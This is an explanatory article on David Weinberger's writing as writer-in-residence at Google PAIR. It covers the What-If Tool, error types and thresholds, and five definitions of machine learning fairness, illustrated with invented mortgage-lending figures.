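# David Weinberger's writing at Google PAIR on machine learning and fairness

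## Who is David Weinberger, and what did he do at Google?

David Weinberger, born in 1950, is an American writer who writes mainly about how technology affects people's ideas. He earned a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Toronto in 1979, taught philosophy until 1986 and then went to work for software companies. His best-known book, *The Cluetrain Manifesto* (2000), written with three co-authors, is about the internet as a social place. His later books cover how people organise information (*Everything Is Miscellaneous*, 2007), what happens to knowledge on a network (*Too Big to Know*, 2012) and how AI and the internet change the way people think about the future (*Everyday Chaos*, 2019). MIT Press scheduled another, *Beautiful Particulars*, for autumn 2026. He has been part of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, since 2004, first as a fellow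 and now, according to the center, as an affiliate.

From 2018 to 2020 he was also writer-in-residence at People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google research group. He wrote a handful of short pieces there on fairness in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

### PAIR and the residency

Google scientists Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas announced PAIR in July 2017 (*PAIR*, 2017). They wanted the group to study the "human side" of AI for three sets of people: the engineers who build the systems, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might work with them, and everyday users. PAIR publishes research and gives away software and teaching material. By 2023 it was part of a larger Google Research team for responsible AI, according to Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry, who led PAIR at the time (*Responsible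 AI at Google Research*, 2023).

Weinberger described his own job in *Five types of AI fairness*, on Joho the Blog, his personal site, on 14 September 2018. It was a part-time experiment, due to last six months. He was to explain machine learning to people who, like him, lacked the technical training to follow it fully, and to think aloud about what it might do to our ideas. Google expected him to be an independent voice, "an outsider on the inside". In December, in *Posts from inside Google*, on Joho the Blog, he reported that the company had kept him on for another six months at its site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He stayed until mid-June 2020. (The starting date is a little blurred. In September he had been there "about 6 weeks", and by December it was six months.)

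Google's pages carried a notice that Weinberger's opinions were his own, but Google employed him and made the tool he was writing about. His explainer on fairness ran on the tool's website, and he thanked several Google developers for helping him work out how to explain the ideas, especially James Wexler, one of the tool's makers. These connections don't make his writing wrong, but they mean that a reader can use it as a friendly explanation and would need another source for an audit.

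The explainer, *Playing with AI Fairness* (2018), appeared within days of the tool's release and explains five definitions of fairness that users can try by pressing buttons. Around the same time he wrote three posts for the Google series *AI Outside In*, and a fourth followed in February 2019. In November 2019 *Harvard Business Review* published his article "How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness", and he spoke at a PAIR symposium in London. PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* includes his essay "Responsible by Design", on what AI designers and policy makers have in common.

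He also edited a site for PAIR on which he interviewed people about AI, justice and culture. In May 2020, for instance, he talked to Sabelo Mhlambi about Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2020), Mhlambi thought that building AI by consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine.

The last work from Weinberger's residency was a podcast. He announced it in July 2020, a month after he had left, in *Getting beneath the usual machine learning metaphors* on Joho the Blog. Over nine episodes, the Google engineer Yannick Assogba helps him train models to play tic-tac-toe and then a harder version of the game, and the two repeatedly face decisions that a person has to make. Weinberger wrote for other Google groups between 2021 and 2024, but his work on fairness definitions dates from his time at PAIR.

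### The What-If Tool

Google released the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018. James Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, presented it as a way to examine a machine learning model without writing code. Before then, people usually had to write a custom program to find out how a model would treat a slightly different case, or whether it worked worse for some groups than for others.

The tool needs a trained model and a set of data to run through it. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen with three tabs.

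The Datapoint Editor shows every case in the data as a dot or a small picture. A user can change a detail of one case, such as a person's age, and run the model again. The user can also find the most similar case that got the opposite prediction, which Google calls a counterfactual. In the launch demonstration, a model using census data predicted with 73% confidence that one person earned more than $50,000 a year. The most similar person with the opposite prediction was slightly different in age and had a different occupation.

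The Features tab shows charts and summary figures for the data, so a user can check, for example, whether some group is barely present. The third tab, Performance + Fairness, counts the model's mistakes, overall or by group. It also has the fairness buttons and sliders that set how confident the model must be for a yes. Wexler's example was a smile detector, with celebrity faces split by whether they had brown hair.

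The team at first had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind as users, but learned from user tests that such people seldom have a trained model and a dataset to hand. Wexler and colleagues write that in practice they restricted themselves to people with some experience of machine learning: computer science students, data scientists, product managers and practitioners.

TensorFlow's official guide, *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*, says users can explore a model without writing code. But the model must run on a particular kind of server, the data must be in a particular file format, and the demonstration begins with installing more software and typing in a long command. Google PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* is easier to use. It offers ready-made examples that run in a web browser, including the smile detector and a model that imitates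 COMPAS, a program that scores people on their risk of committing another crime. The non-technical readers Weinberger was writing for could therefore try Google's examples, but they mostly could not examine a model that had made a decision about them.

The What-If Tool is still available in 2026, but Google no longer seems to be developing it. The browser examples are online, and PAIR still listed the tool on its *Tools & Platforms* page in January. The latest release is version 1.8.1 from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects. When a user asked about a missing function in November 2022, the reply on Google's *What-If Tool* discussion list was that the team had "no plans to add new features such as this". Ecosyste.ms, another tracking site, dates the last change to the project's files to September 2024.

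PAIR has put its effort into a newer program, the Learning Interpretability Tool. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, which introduced the program under its earlier name, says it builds on lessons from the What-If Tool. It was first made for language models. Dixon and Terry reported that PAIR extended it in 2023 to images and tabular data, the kinds of data the What-If Tool mainly handled.

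### Two kinds of error and a threshold

"Machine Learning's Triangle of Error", Weinberger's *AI Outside In* post of November 2018, explains a few basic ideas needed to understand the fairness buttons.

Many machine learning systems are classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A classifier might sort photos by whether they show a beach, or loan applications by whether the bank should approve them. Developers train it on thousands or even millions of reliably labelled examples, from which it learns the patterns that go with each category. They usually hold back some of the labelled examples, then run those through the finished system and count its mistakes by comparing its answers with the labels.

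A system looking for photos of beaches can make two kinds of mistake. It may include a photo of a desert, which is called a false positive, or leave out a real beach, which is called a false negative. Weinberger thinks these names confuse just about everyone, including many professionals, because "positive" refers to the category and doesn't mean "good". For example, if a system is looking for cups that are not full, a full cup that it puts in the "not full" pile is a false positive, even though "not full" sounds like a negative. He prefers "false alarm" for a false positive and "missed target" for a false negative.

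For a lender whose positive category is "approve", a false positive is an approved borrower who defaults, and a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid. The standard terms are useful here because "false alarm" is an odd name for a loan that went bad. Lenders have trouble counting their false negatives because they rarely find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

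Which error is worse depends on what the system is for. Weinberger's main example is the body scanner at an airport, which does not involve machine learning but has the same trade-off between errors. Most of the passengers it beeps at are harmless. Security staff accept this because a needless pat-down takes a minute of a passenger's time, while a missed weapon could kill a planeload of people. If they set the scanner to beep less often, more real threats might get through.

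If a system recommends preventive surgery, a false positive could mean that a patient loses a healthy kidney, so nobody would want the airport's setting. If a system picks out neighbourhoods for heavy police patrols, a high rate of false positives may leave residents feeling targeted and turn them against the police. An online bookshop can miss many books that a customer would have liked, as long as the ones it recommends are good.

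The third corner of Weinberger's triangle is the confidence threshold, the setting that moves a system between these errors. A classifier typically scores how strongly each case fits the category, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the minimum score that counts as a yes. In Weinberger's example, smiles are scored from 0 to 10. A broad, toothy grin gets a 9, and Clint Eastwood, whose smile is subtle, gets a 5. If the threshold is 6, Eastwood is classified as "not smiling", which is a false negative. But the same threshold correctly excludes other faces that score a 5 and really aren't smiling.

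To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose five of the people in a set of ten photos are smiling and score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4. The other five are not smiling and score 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Minimum score to count as smiling | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold classifies all ten faces correctly, because one of the unsmiling faces scores higher than three of the smiling ones. A threshold of 4 produces the fewest total errors, but someone who badly wanted to avoid false positives would reasonably choose 8. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both at once, the developers would have to improve the classifier with better data or a better method. Weinberger says this is always worth doing.

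His medical example, from "Confidence Everywhere!", the first *AI Outside In* post, shows the stakes more clearly. A system sorts scans of suspicious growths into malignant and benign. If doctors set it to call a growth malignant only when it is 99% confident, it will miss many cancers. If they set the threshold at 1%, it will catch almost all of them, but many patients will get frightening news and unnecessary tests. Weinberger would lean towards the low threshold, since a missed cancer harms a patient more than an unnecessary check does. He leaves the exact number open. Choosing it would require deciding how many unnecessary tests are worth one cancer found early, which the example doesn't address.

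In the same post he calls machine learning systems "humble", because they deal in probabilities where people like to sound certain. This is too generous, since a score of 99% is the system's own output and can be badly off. Dixon and Terry describe a later PAIR essay about models that are very confident and completely wrong. The trade-off still holds when the scores aren't accurate probabilities, as long as real cases tend to score higher than the rest.

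Weinberger opens the "Triangle of Error" post by saying that machine learning systems "think" about fairness in terms of the two errors and the threshold. Strictly, those three things describe how a system errs, and fairness comes in only when somebody asks who bears the errors. Weinberger raises that question with the example of a lender whose system might wrongly turn away far more applicants among women or racial minorities than among everyone else. The lender could change the threshold, but it would first have to decide what result it wanted, and Weinberger is clear that the system cannot make that decision.

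## What are the five kinds of fairness in "Playing with AI Fairness"?

Weinberger explains the five kinds of fairness through a story about a mortgage lender. The lender uses a machine learning system to sort loan applications, only 30% of which come from women. The lender asks five respected ethicists, fairness activists and customer advocates what mix of men and women would be fair. By the end of their first meeting, they have five different answers, one for each fairness button in the What-If Tool.

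The story contains few numbers, so this example, which is not Weinberger's, uses invented ones to compare the answers. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, and the system scores each of them. The scores are accurate, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, as would 40% of those who score 0.4.

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.4 | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 men | 350 | 350 | 420 |
| 300 women | 75 | 225 | 150 |

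An applicant who would repay is a "good risk", and a group's base rate is the share of its members who are good risks. Here, that is 60% for men and 50% for women. The lender sees only the scores, so it doesn't know which applicants are good risks.

### Group unaware

Expert #1 thinks the lender should ignore gender. If the system recommends loans only to men it rates at least 60% likely to repay, it should use the same cutoff for women, even if every approved applicant turns out to be a man. Otherwise, the expert argues, the lender would have to reject a qualified man to make room for a less qualified woman, because it can approve only so many loans. Expert #1 would also go to great lengths to remove gender from the data, along with proxies, which are other details that reveal an applicant's gender.

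The lender picks one threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.6, it approves 350 men and 75 women, and 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay. But 280 of the 420 men who would repay get a loan (67%), compared with only 60 of the 150 women who would (40%). The other 90 women who would repay have a score of 0.4, which doesn't distinguish them from the 135 women with the same score who would default.

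Removing gender from the data may also do less than Expert #1 hopes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective, because a system can work out the missing detail from others. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly more common among women. One visit reveals very little, but many such clues in a browsing history can together predict gender quite accurately. Expert #1 also wants the proxies removed, but if most of the useful details are weak proxies, the lender can't remove them all and still predict repayment well.

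A single threshold can produce unequal results even when two groups have the same base rate. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt present a loan simulator that was a forerunner of the What-If Tool. Its "blue" and "orange" groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores are spread differently. When the bank uses the most profitable single threshold, the orange group gets fewer loans.

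### Group thresholds

Expert #2 replies that the scores themselves may be unfair to women, because the system learned from data that reflect historical bias. For instance, women are more likely to have gaps of several months in their work histories, such as for maternity leave, and the system might count these gaps against them. Expert #2 says the lender should be able to set a separate threshold for each gender. Weinberger's example is 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women.

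In the made-up example, those thresholds would approve 350 men and all 300 women, and half of the women would default. This looks reckless only because the example assumes the scores are accurate, which leaves no bias for Expert #2 to correct. If women who score 0.4 actually repaid 70% of the time, they would meet the 60% standard set for men, and a lower threshold for women would correct the system's mistake.

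How far to lower the threshold is a harder question. Weinberger doesn't explain why it should be 0.3 rather than, say, 0.5, and using separate thresholds doesn't settle this because it includes no target. It is a method rather than a definition of fairness. The other three experts each name something that should be equal for men and women, and a lender could use separate thresholds to achieve that equality.

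The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a version of this in real lending. It found that people in low- and moderate-income areas had less access to credit than people elsewhere, even when lenders used more sophisticated models. Lenders could equalise access by requiring a lower credit score in those areas, but they would have to consider the applicant's neighbourhood, which is the kind of sensitive information Expert #1 wants them to ignore.

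### Demographic parity

Expert #3 thinks the approved applicants should have the same gender mix as all the applicants. If 30% of the applicants are women, 30% of the people who get loans should be women. This amounts to approving the same share of each group:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

The left side means the probability of approval among women, and the right side means the same among men.

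If the lender keeps approving 350 men, which is half of them, it must also approve half of the women, or 150. It would approve the 75 women who score 0.8 and 75 of those who score 0.4. No threshold can separate women with the same score, so the lender would have to draw lots among the lower group. Real scores vary more, so a threshold can usually get close enough to the required share. No man loses a loan, because the example doesn't limit the number of loans. If the lender could make only 425, as it did with the single threshold, about 50 of the high-scoring men would lose out, as Expert #1 feared.

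Expert #4 points out that a lender could achieve demographic parity by offering loans to women at random. In the example, if it drew 150 names from all 300 women, half of those chosen would default, compared with 40% if it approved the high scorers first. *Classification* explains that careless selection can also harm the group later. A company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate, will see the second group perform worse and may hold that record against the group.

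Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity would rule out a system that predicted repayment perfectly, which they think can hardly count as discrimination. Such a system would approve 420 men and 150 women, which is 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The objection is strong if the lender's only job is to predict repayment, but less convincing to someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in base rates and lenders should help undo it.

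### Equal opportunity

Expert #4 would compare only the good risks. If 90% of the men who are good risks get loans, the lender shouldn't approve just 40% of the women who are. The formal definition comes from Hardt and colleagues:

P(approved | woman who would repay) = P(approved | man who would repay)

Researchers call this share the true positive rate. Under the single threshold, 67% of the male good risks got loans, so the lender would need to approve 100 of the 150 female good risks to match. The 75 women who score 0.8 include 60 of them. To reach the other 40, the lender must also approve 100 women who score 0.4, for a total of 175. That is 58% of the women, compared with 50% of the men, even though women have the lower base rate. The lender must approve so many women because most of the female good risks have low scores.

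Weinberger describes the good risks as people "likely to succeed", which is slightly imprecise. The definition covers people who would in fact repay, whatever their score. If it covered only people with high scores, the single threshold would already satisfy it, since everyone who scores 0.8 gets a loan.

Hardt and colleagues like this definition partly because the lender loses money when it can't tell who will repay. Of the 100 extra women, 60 would default, so the lender has a reason to build a better system that could pick out the 40 who would repay. A perfect system would also satisfy equal opportunity, but not necessarily demographic parity.

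But the definition doesn't cover people who would default. In the example, half of the women who would default now get a loan, compared with a quarter of the men. Hardt and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, equalized odds, which also requires those shares to match. Both rules depend on knowing who would repay, which is hard to establish for rejected applicants. *Classification* also warns that the outcomes developers use to measure merit can reflect existing injustice.

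### Equal accuracy

Expert #5 thinks the lender should be right about men and women equally often, counting both approvals and denials:

P(correct decision | woman) = P(correct decision | man)

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a survey of the field, lists this as "overall accuracy equality". With the single threshold, the lender is right about 490 of the 700 men, or 70%. Of those 490, 280 get a loan and repay it, and 210 don't get one and would have defaulted. The lender is right about 195 of the 300 women, or 65%.

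The lender can't do better than 65% for women with these scores, because turning down a woman who scores 0.4 is right 60% of the time and approving her is right only 40% of the time. To make its accuracy equal for men and women, it would have to make more mistakes about men. It could approve 175 of the men who score 0.4 or turn down about 58 of the men who score 0.8, but neither change would get more women loans.

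Expert #5 worried that the system might wrongly reject women more often than men. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it counts a bad loan and a wrongful rejection as equal mistakes. If the lender approves the 175 extra men, its decisions are wrong for 35% of each group. But most of its mistakes about men are loans that go bad (175 out of 245), while most of its mistakes about women are rejections of people who would have repaid (90 out of 105).

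Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* gives an example with real data, in which a hypothetical lender approves loans using a model that predicts who has a high income. The model is more accurate for women than for men, yet the lender would approve 28% of the men and only 10% of the women.

This table compares the results of the five answers in the made-up example. It also includes precision, the share of approved applicants who repay.

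| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Good risks approved (men / women) | Accuracy (men / women) | Precision (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group unaware, 0.6 | 350 | 75 | 67% / 40% | 70% / 65% | 80% / 80% |
| Group thresholds, 0.6 and 0.3 | 350 | 300 | 67% / 100% | 70% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| Demographic parity | 350 | 150 | 67% / 60% | 70% / 60% | 80% / 60% |
| Equal opportunity | 350 | 175 | 67% / 67% | 70% / 58% | 80% / 57% |
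| Equal accuracy | 525 | 75 | 83% / 40% | 65% / 65% | 67% / 80% |

In Weinberger's story, the experts are still arguing amicably when morning comes. They keep finding situations in which each idea of fairness seems appropriate. Weinberger doesn't choose a winner, and he notes that the tool leaves out other things that affect fairness, such as the social context and what happens after the decision.

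### How the buttons work

The fairness buttons don't do everything the experts ask for. According to Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model doesn't learn from what users do in the tool. The buttons are available only for models that sort cases into two categories. Each button changes the threshold or thresholds without changing the scores.

For demographic parity, the tool tries every threshold from 0 to 1 for one group, in steps of 0.01. For each, it finds the threshold for the other group that gives the closest approval rate. Then it picks the pair with the least costly mistakes.

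Users decide how bad each kind of error is relative to the other by setting the cost ratio. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* defines this as the cost of a false positive (here, a bad loan) compared with the cost of a false negative (rejecting someone who would have repaid). The ratio starts at 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

If the scores are accurate, a simple formula gives the best threshold. Approving an applicant has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*), where *c* is the cost ratio and *p* is the applicant's chance of repaying. Rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of *p*. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and the 0.6 in Weinberger's story corresponds to a ratio of 1.5.

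The cost ratio also affects who gains from a fairness button. Suppose a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, as in the simulator by Wattenberg and colleagues. In the made-up example, the lender could achieve demographic parity by approving half of each group and make $20,000, but it would make $25,000 by approving a quarter of each. Women would then get the same 75 loans as with the single threshold, and 175 high-scoring men would lose theirs.

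Google PAIR's census walkthrough shows a milder version of this. To reach demographic parity, the tool sets thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, and 16% of each group get loans. The approval rate rises by 6 percentage points for women and falls by 12 for men.

Two of the buttons don't do quite what the experts describe. Wexler and colleagues list the "group unaware" strategy as "single threshold", which is a more accurate name. Expert #1 wanted gender and its proxies removed from the data, but the button only gives everyone the same threshold. If the model gives women lower scores because they are women, it will keep doing so.

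The "group thresholds" button is further from Expert #2's idea. Wexler and colleagues define it as separate thresholds based only on the cost ratio, so it looks for the lowest-cost threshold within each group and makes no allowance for past bias. In the made-up example, with the cost ratio at 1, the button would change nothing, because the lowest-cost policy for both groups is to approve people who score 0.8 and reject people who score 0.4, which the single threshold already does.

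The button can make a difference when the same score means different things for men and women, because the tool compares the scores with the recorded outcomes. It might then lower the threshold for women, but only because this reduces the cost of errors. In the loan simulator, the equivalent button is labeled "max profit", and pressing it holds the blue group to a higher standard than the orange group, although both are equally likely to repay. To try Expert #2's proposal, a user would have to move the sliders by hand.

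### A mix-up about equal opportunity

Weinberger explains equal opportunity correctly when he introduces Expert #4, but he gets it wrong a few paragraphs later. To contrast the two ideas, Expert #5 says that under equal opportunity the system will be wrong about the people it approves equally often for men and women. This describes equal precision, which is a different condition:

P(would repay | approved woman) = P(would repay | approved man)

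Equal opportunity depends on what share of the people who would repay get loans, whereas precision is the share of people given loans who repay. In the made-up example, the single threshold gives a precision of 80% for both men and women, but it turns away 60% of the women who would repay and only 33% of the men who would. A lender who relied on Expert #5's description would therefore wrongly think it had achieved equal opportunity.

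Wexler and colleagues make a similar slip in their table of strategies. They define equal opportunity by the share of correct predictions among cases the model classifies as positive. They cite the work on the loan simulator for this definition, but the simulator's page defines equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues do.

The button probably works correctly, and the mistake seems to be in the descriptions. Robinson (2019), in *Building ML models for everyone*, a Google guide to the tool, writes that the equal opportunity strategy ensures "an equal true positive rate". Google's *Fairness* course material also compares acceptance rates among qualified candidates.

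Weinberger wrote on Joho the Blog that his explanations were "less clear than I (or you, I'm sure) would like", but that at least they contained no math.

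## Why does Weinberger think machine learning makes people define fairness?

The five experts in Weinberger's mortgage story argue until morning because the lender needs a rule that a computer can follow. People rarely have to say what they mean by "fair" in that much detail. Weinberger thinks machine learning will make them do it more often, and that this will be good for them. He built up the argument over several short pieces, and in order it runs like this:

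1. People agree more easily that something is unfair than on what would be fair.
2. They have managed anyway, because fairness is a vague idea that leaves room for intuition.
3. A machine learning system needs an exact statement of what counts as success.
4. So the people who build one have to choose among kinds of fairness.
5. That choice belongs to people and not to the system.

The contrast between unfairness and fairness comes from *Where fairness ends*, an undated essay from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Weinberger writes that fairness can look as simple as not treating people differently because of irrelevant differences. For example, two children get the same number of cookies unless there is a good reason to give one more. But people who agree that a situation is unfair can disagree for generations about the remedy, as Americans have over affirmative action. Remedies are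 harder to agree on because they involve dividing limited resources, using uncertain information, among people who won't all get what they want, while people can complain just by naming something intolerable.

This seems right about remedies, but the essay's example suggests that unfairness can also be hard to spot. If only 30% of the people a lender approves are women, that looks unfair. But if only 30% of the applicants were women, Weinberger's answer to whether it is fair is "It depends". People don't need a definition of fairness to object to a lender that turns down every woman, but in less extreme cases they may need one to tell whether there is a problem.

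Weinberger wrote on Joho the Blog in September 2018 that fairness has been useful because it is "vague enough to allow our intuition to guide us". He presented this as his main conclusion. He gave no example, but one would be a bank manager who decides on loans one at a time and can make allowances for a customer's bad luck without saying how much bad luck makes up for how much missing income. Two managers could follow quite different rules, both call themselves fair, and never find out that they disagree.

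In "Responsible by Design", his essay in Google PAIR's 2019 symposium reader, Weinberger finds it slightly ironic that developers don't have to write a machine learning system's rules, since the system learns them from data, but still have to say precisely what counts as a successfully trained system. They do this with a formula, often called a loss function, that scores the system's answers during training. The system adjusts itself to improve the score, so anything the formula leaves out has no direct effect on what it learns.

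In "Playing with AI Fairness", Weinberger gives two reasons why choosing a kind of fairness is hard. People often disagree about which kind to apply, and every kind involves trade-offs, some of them "wrenching". He concludes that humans should make the choice. Software can't work out from a record of past loans which definition a lender ought to use. His conclusion is also a moral view, since a lender could have a program pick whichever definition costs the least money, and Weinberger thinks people should decide instead.

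### From "a big mess" to Acme Mortgage Loans

In the 2018 blog post, Weinberger expected the effort to be "a big mess" at first because people had no vocabulary for the varieties of fairness and didn't agree about them. Once people had worked through the mess, he wrote, "we'll be better at being fair". He didn't explain who "we" were or how the mess would lead to an improvement.

*Harvard Business Review* published "How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness", with Weinberger's thesis in the title, on 6 November 2019. Eight days later, PAIR held its London symposium on participatory machine learning, in which the people a system affects are actively involved in building it. "Responsible by Design", in the reader for that event, is more specific than the blog post about who should define fairness.

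The essay's fictional lender, Acme Mortgage Loans, wants a system to find the hundred best applicants, so it has to tell its developers what "best" means. It could want the hundred people most likely to repay, or the mix of risk and loan size that makes the most money. It might give up some revenue to reduce the chance of a catastrophic series of defaults. Or it might accept more risk on small loans to help lower-income families buy their first homes.

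These definitions can favour different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that Acme earns 10% of a loan when the borrower repays and loses 20% when the borrower defaults. An applicant who wants $100,000 and is 95% likely to repay would bring in $8,500 on average. One who wants $400,000 and is 85% likely to repay would bring in $22,000. Acme would prefer the smaller loan if it wanted to limit its risk and the larger one if it wanted more profit. If women tended to ask for smaller loans, this choice would affect how many women got loans, even if nobody at Acme had mentioned gender.

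In Weinberger's story, Acme might find that under some definitions of success, women get only 10% of the recommended loans, although they make up 30% of the applicants. Some people at Acme might call this fair as long as gender and its proxies played no part. Others would want women to get about 30% of the loans, even if Acme had to accept a higher risk of default from them. Still others would want 51%, to match women's share of the national population.

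The 51% target isn't one of the What-If Tool's five options. If 700 men and 300 women applied for the hundred loans, giving women 30% of the loans would mean approving 10% of each group, while giving them 51% would mean approving 17% of the women and 7% of the men. A supporter of the 51% target could reply that the pool of applicants is already skewed if unfair treatment has discouraged women from applying.

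Another view at Acme is that the percentage of false positives should be the same for men and women, and likewise the percentage of false negatives. Weinberger doesn't say what these are percentages of. In the earlier made-up example with a single threshold of 0.6, 20% of the approved men default, and so do 20% of the approved women. But of all the people who would default if they got a loan, the lender approves 25% of the men and only 10% of the women. So the same decisions treat men and women equally by the first measure but not by the second. The ambiguity does little harm in an essay for general readers, and it helps Weinberger's case, because a developer would have to ask him what he meant before programming the rule.

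Weinberger wants a wide range of people to settle such questions: the company, the engineers and designers, and members of the communities the system will affect. He argues that when a team guesses at people's interests without involving them, it takes away their power and will probably guess wrong. The technical staff can explain which kinds of fairness are available and build tools for comparing them.

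He compares this work to planning a city's transport. Bike lanes reduce pollution but take road space from drivers at rush hour. Express lanes shorten commutes but may leave local shops with fewer passing customers. Most of these conflicts have no solution that satisfies everyone, so planners have to make trade-offs, preferably after talking to as many different residents as they can.

Designers of self-driving cars face similar conflicts. Lower speeds would save lives but make journeys longer. Very low speeds might do the least environmental damage per car, but most of that benefit would disappear if few people used the cars. Weinberger adds that regulators may not want to leave such decisions to the designers. He points out that even if self-driving cars cut US traffic deaths by 90%, about 3,600 people would still die each year, so designers may need to plan for the people their system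 fails.

This makes it much clearer who "we" refers to in the blog post, but not who decides when applicants and shareholders want different things. Weinberger says the discussion should enable Acme to make "an informed choice", which seems to leave the decision with Acme.

### Does fairness stop being useful?

In his essay for the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Weinberger says that once people have identified an unfairness, the concept of fairness "stops being of much help", and they have to argue about values and trade-offs. He imagines a lender that improves its gender balance by approving men when the system is 80% confident they will repay, and women when it is 70% confident. How much risk should the lender have to take? Should it make loans more likely to end in default, when a default can be catastrophic for the borrower? Does owning a home improve women's opportunities more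 than men's? Weinberger thinks people should welcome machine learning if it makes them face questions like these.

This seems to conflict with his hope in 2018. If the concept of fairness helps so little in finding a remedy, it is unclear why making it more precise would make anyone fairer.

Both claims can be true, because Weinberger hoped people would get better at being fair, which they could do without agreeing on a definition. Precision helps by showing them how much is at stake. If the system's scores are accurate, about 30 of every 100 women right at the lower threshold would default, compared with 20 of every 100 men right at theirs. The lender and its critics can then discuss whether lending to 70 women who will repay is worth 30 defaults, which is more productive than trading accusations of bias. Weinberger calls false positives, confidence levels and similar ideas "extraordinarily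 useful concepts" for these arguments.

But he goes too far in saying that the arguments are no longer about fairness. Most people would call it a question of fairness who should bear the risk of a bad loan, or whether people whom lenders used to shut out deserve easier terms now, because both are about sharing burdens and benefits. A formula can't answer these questions, but the broader idea of fairness can help. This is a problem for Weinberger's account of moving from vagueness to precision, because people seem to need the vague idea to choose among the precise ones.

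The same difficulty comes up in *What fairness can learn from AI* (2020), Weinberger's talk for a Harvard Business School executive programme, where he asked what counts as relevant and what trade-offs are necessary to be "fair". The rule about cookies depends on the first question because it forbids only *irrelevant* differences in treatment. Data can show how well a career gap for maternity leave predicts repayment, but people have to decide whether it would be fair to hold the gap against an applicant.

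### Choosing without deliberating

Weinberger's claim that developers have to choose among kinds of fairness doesn't quite follow from the way machine learning works. A lender has to define success, but it can define it as predicting who will repay, and the system will train on that without any mention of women, men or fairness. The system also needs a threshold before it can approve or deny anyone, but a developer can accept the default. The What-If Tool, for instance, initially treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A developer who leaves that setting alone has decided how much wrongly rejecting an applicant matters, perhaps without noticing.

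In this minimal sense the developer can't avoid choosing, because the system will run with some objective and some threshold. Machine learning also creates an opportunity to deliberate, but it doesn't make people compare the alternatives, give reasons for them or be willing to change their minds.

Developers could easily miss that opportunity. Before the What-If Tool, they often had to write custom code to compare a model's results for different groups, as Wexler and colleagues noted, so it was less work to skip the comparison. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) warned that any engineer with a dataset could build a notion of fairness into a system without allowing for disagreement or community consensus. The paper proposed that a system can be fair only if someone justifies the choice of definition in its context. Without that justification, an engineer may define fairness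 precisely without anyone learning anything about it.

In Weinberger's stories, people always start the discussion. The mortgage lender appoints five experts. The people at Acme see how few women would get loans, and Weinberger writes that this "should occasion deliberations", which is advice about what to do next. Nothing in the software would stop them from ignoring the result and going ahead.

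The blog post predicted that machine learning would "force" people to be specific. The *Harvard Business Review* title has "pushes", which is closer to the truth. Machine learning makes it harder for people to stay vague once someone asks. A bank manager can say that she treats everyone fairly without explaining what she means. A lender with a model has a threshold and an approval rate for each group it keeps records on. A regulator or journalist can ask why the threshold is 0.6 and not 0.5, but only if they can get this information. The lender may then have to defend a number that nobody discussed when the system was built.

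### What has he said since leaving PAIR?

Weinberger returned to the mortgage example in the spring of 2024, in an interview with Jane McConnell for the podcast Imaginize World. This time the lender has already checked that the data are representative and removed gender and its proxies, but the system still recommends far fewer women than their share of the applicants would suggest. The AI developer offers to adjust the thresholds to produce any split the managers want, whether 50/50 or 60/40 in either direction. One of the managers objects that a system that doesn't use gender is already fair.

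In 2018 Weinberger complained that people lacked both a vocabulary for fairness and agreement about it. By 2024 there were plenty of names for types of fairness, and he thought there might be a dozen or even twenty types, but "we don't have good ways of deciding" among them. He also observed that people are very uncomfortable giving an exact number for a threshold, and said that having to discuss one is valuable.

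He added that philosophers paid "zero attention" to fairness until the 1970s. This is an exaggeration, since Aristotle spent a whole book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* on justice, including what makes a share fair. But Weinberger was mainly interested in how AI changes people's ideas about fairness. He said he had little to add to others' work on the practical harm that unfair systems do.

Another example in the interview doesn't fit his argument about thresholds so well. Someone asked an image generator for "selfies" of people from different periods and cultures, and it gave even Aztec warriors a big American smile. Weinberger said he more or less knew the parameters in the mortgage case, but he didn't know whether the developers here should aim for historical accuracy or give users the cheerful selfie they probably expect, and he suspected there might not be an answer. A lender can compare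 approval rates and errors for men and women, but there is nothing as obvious to count in a generated picture.

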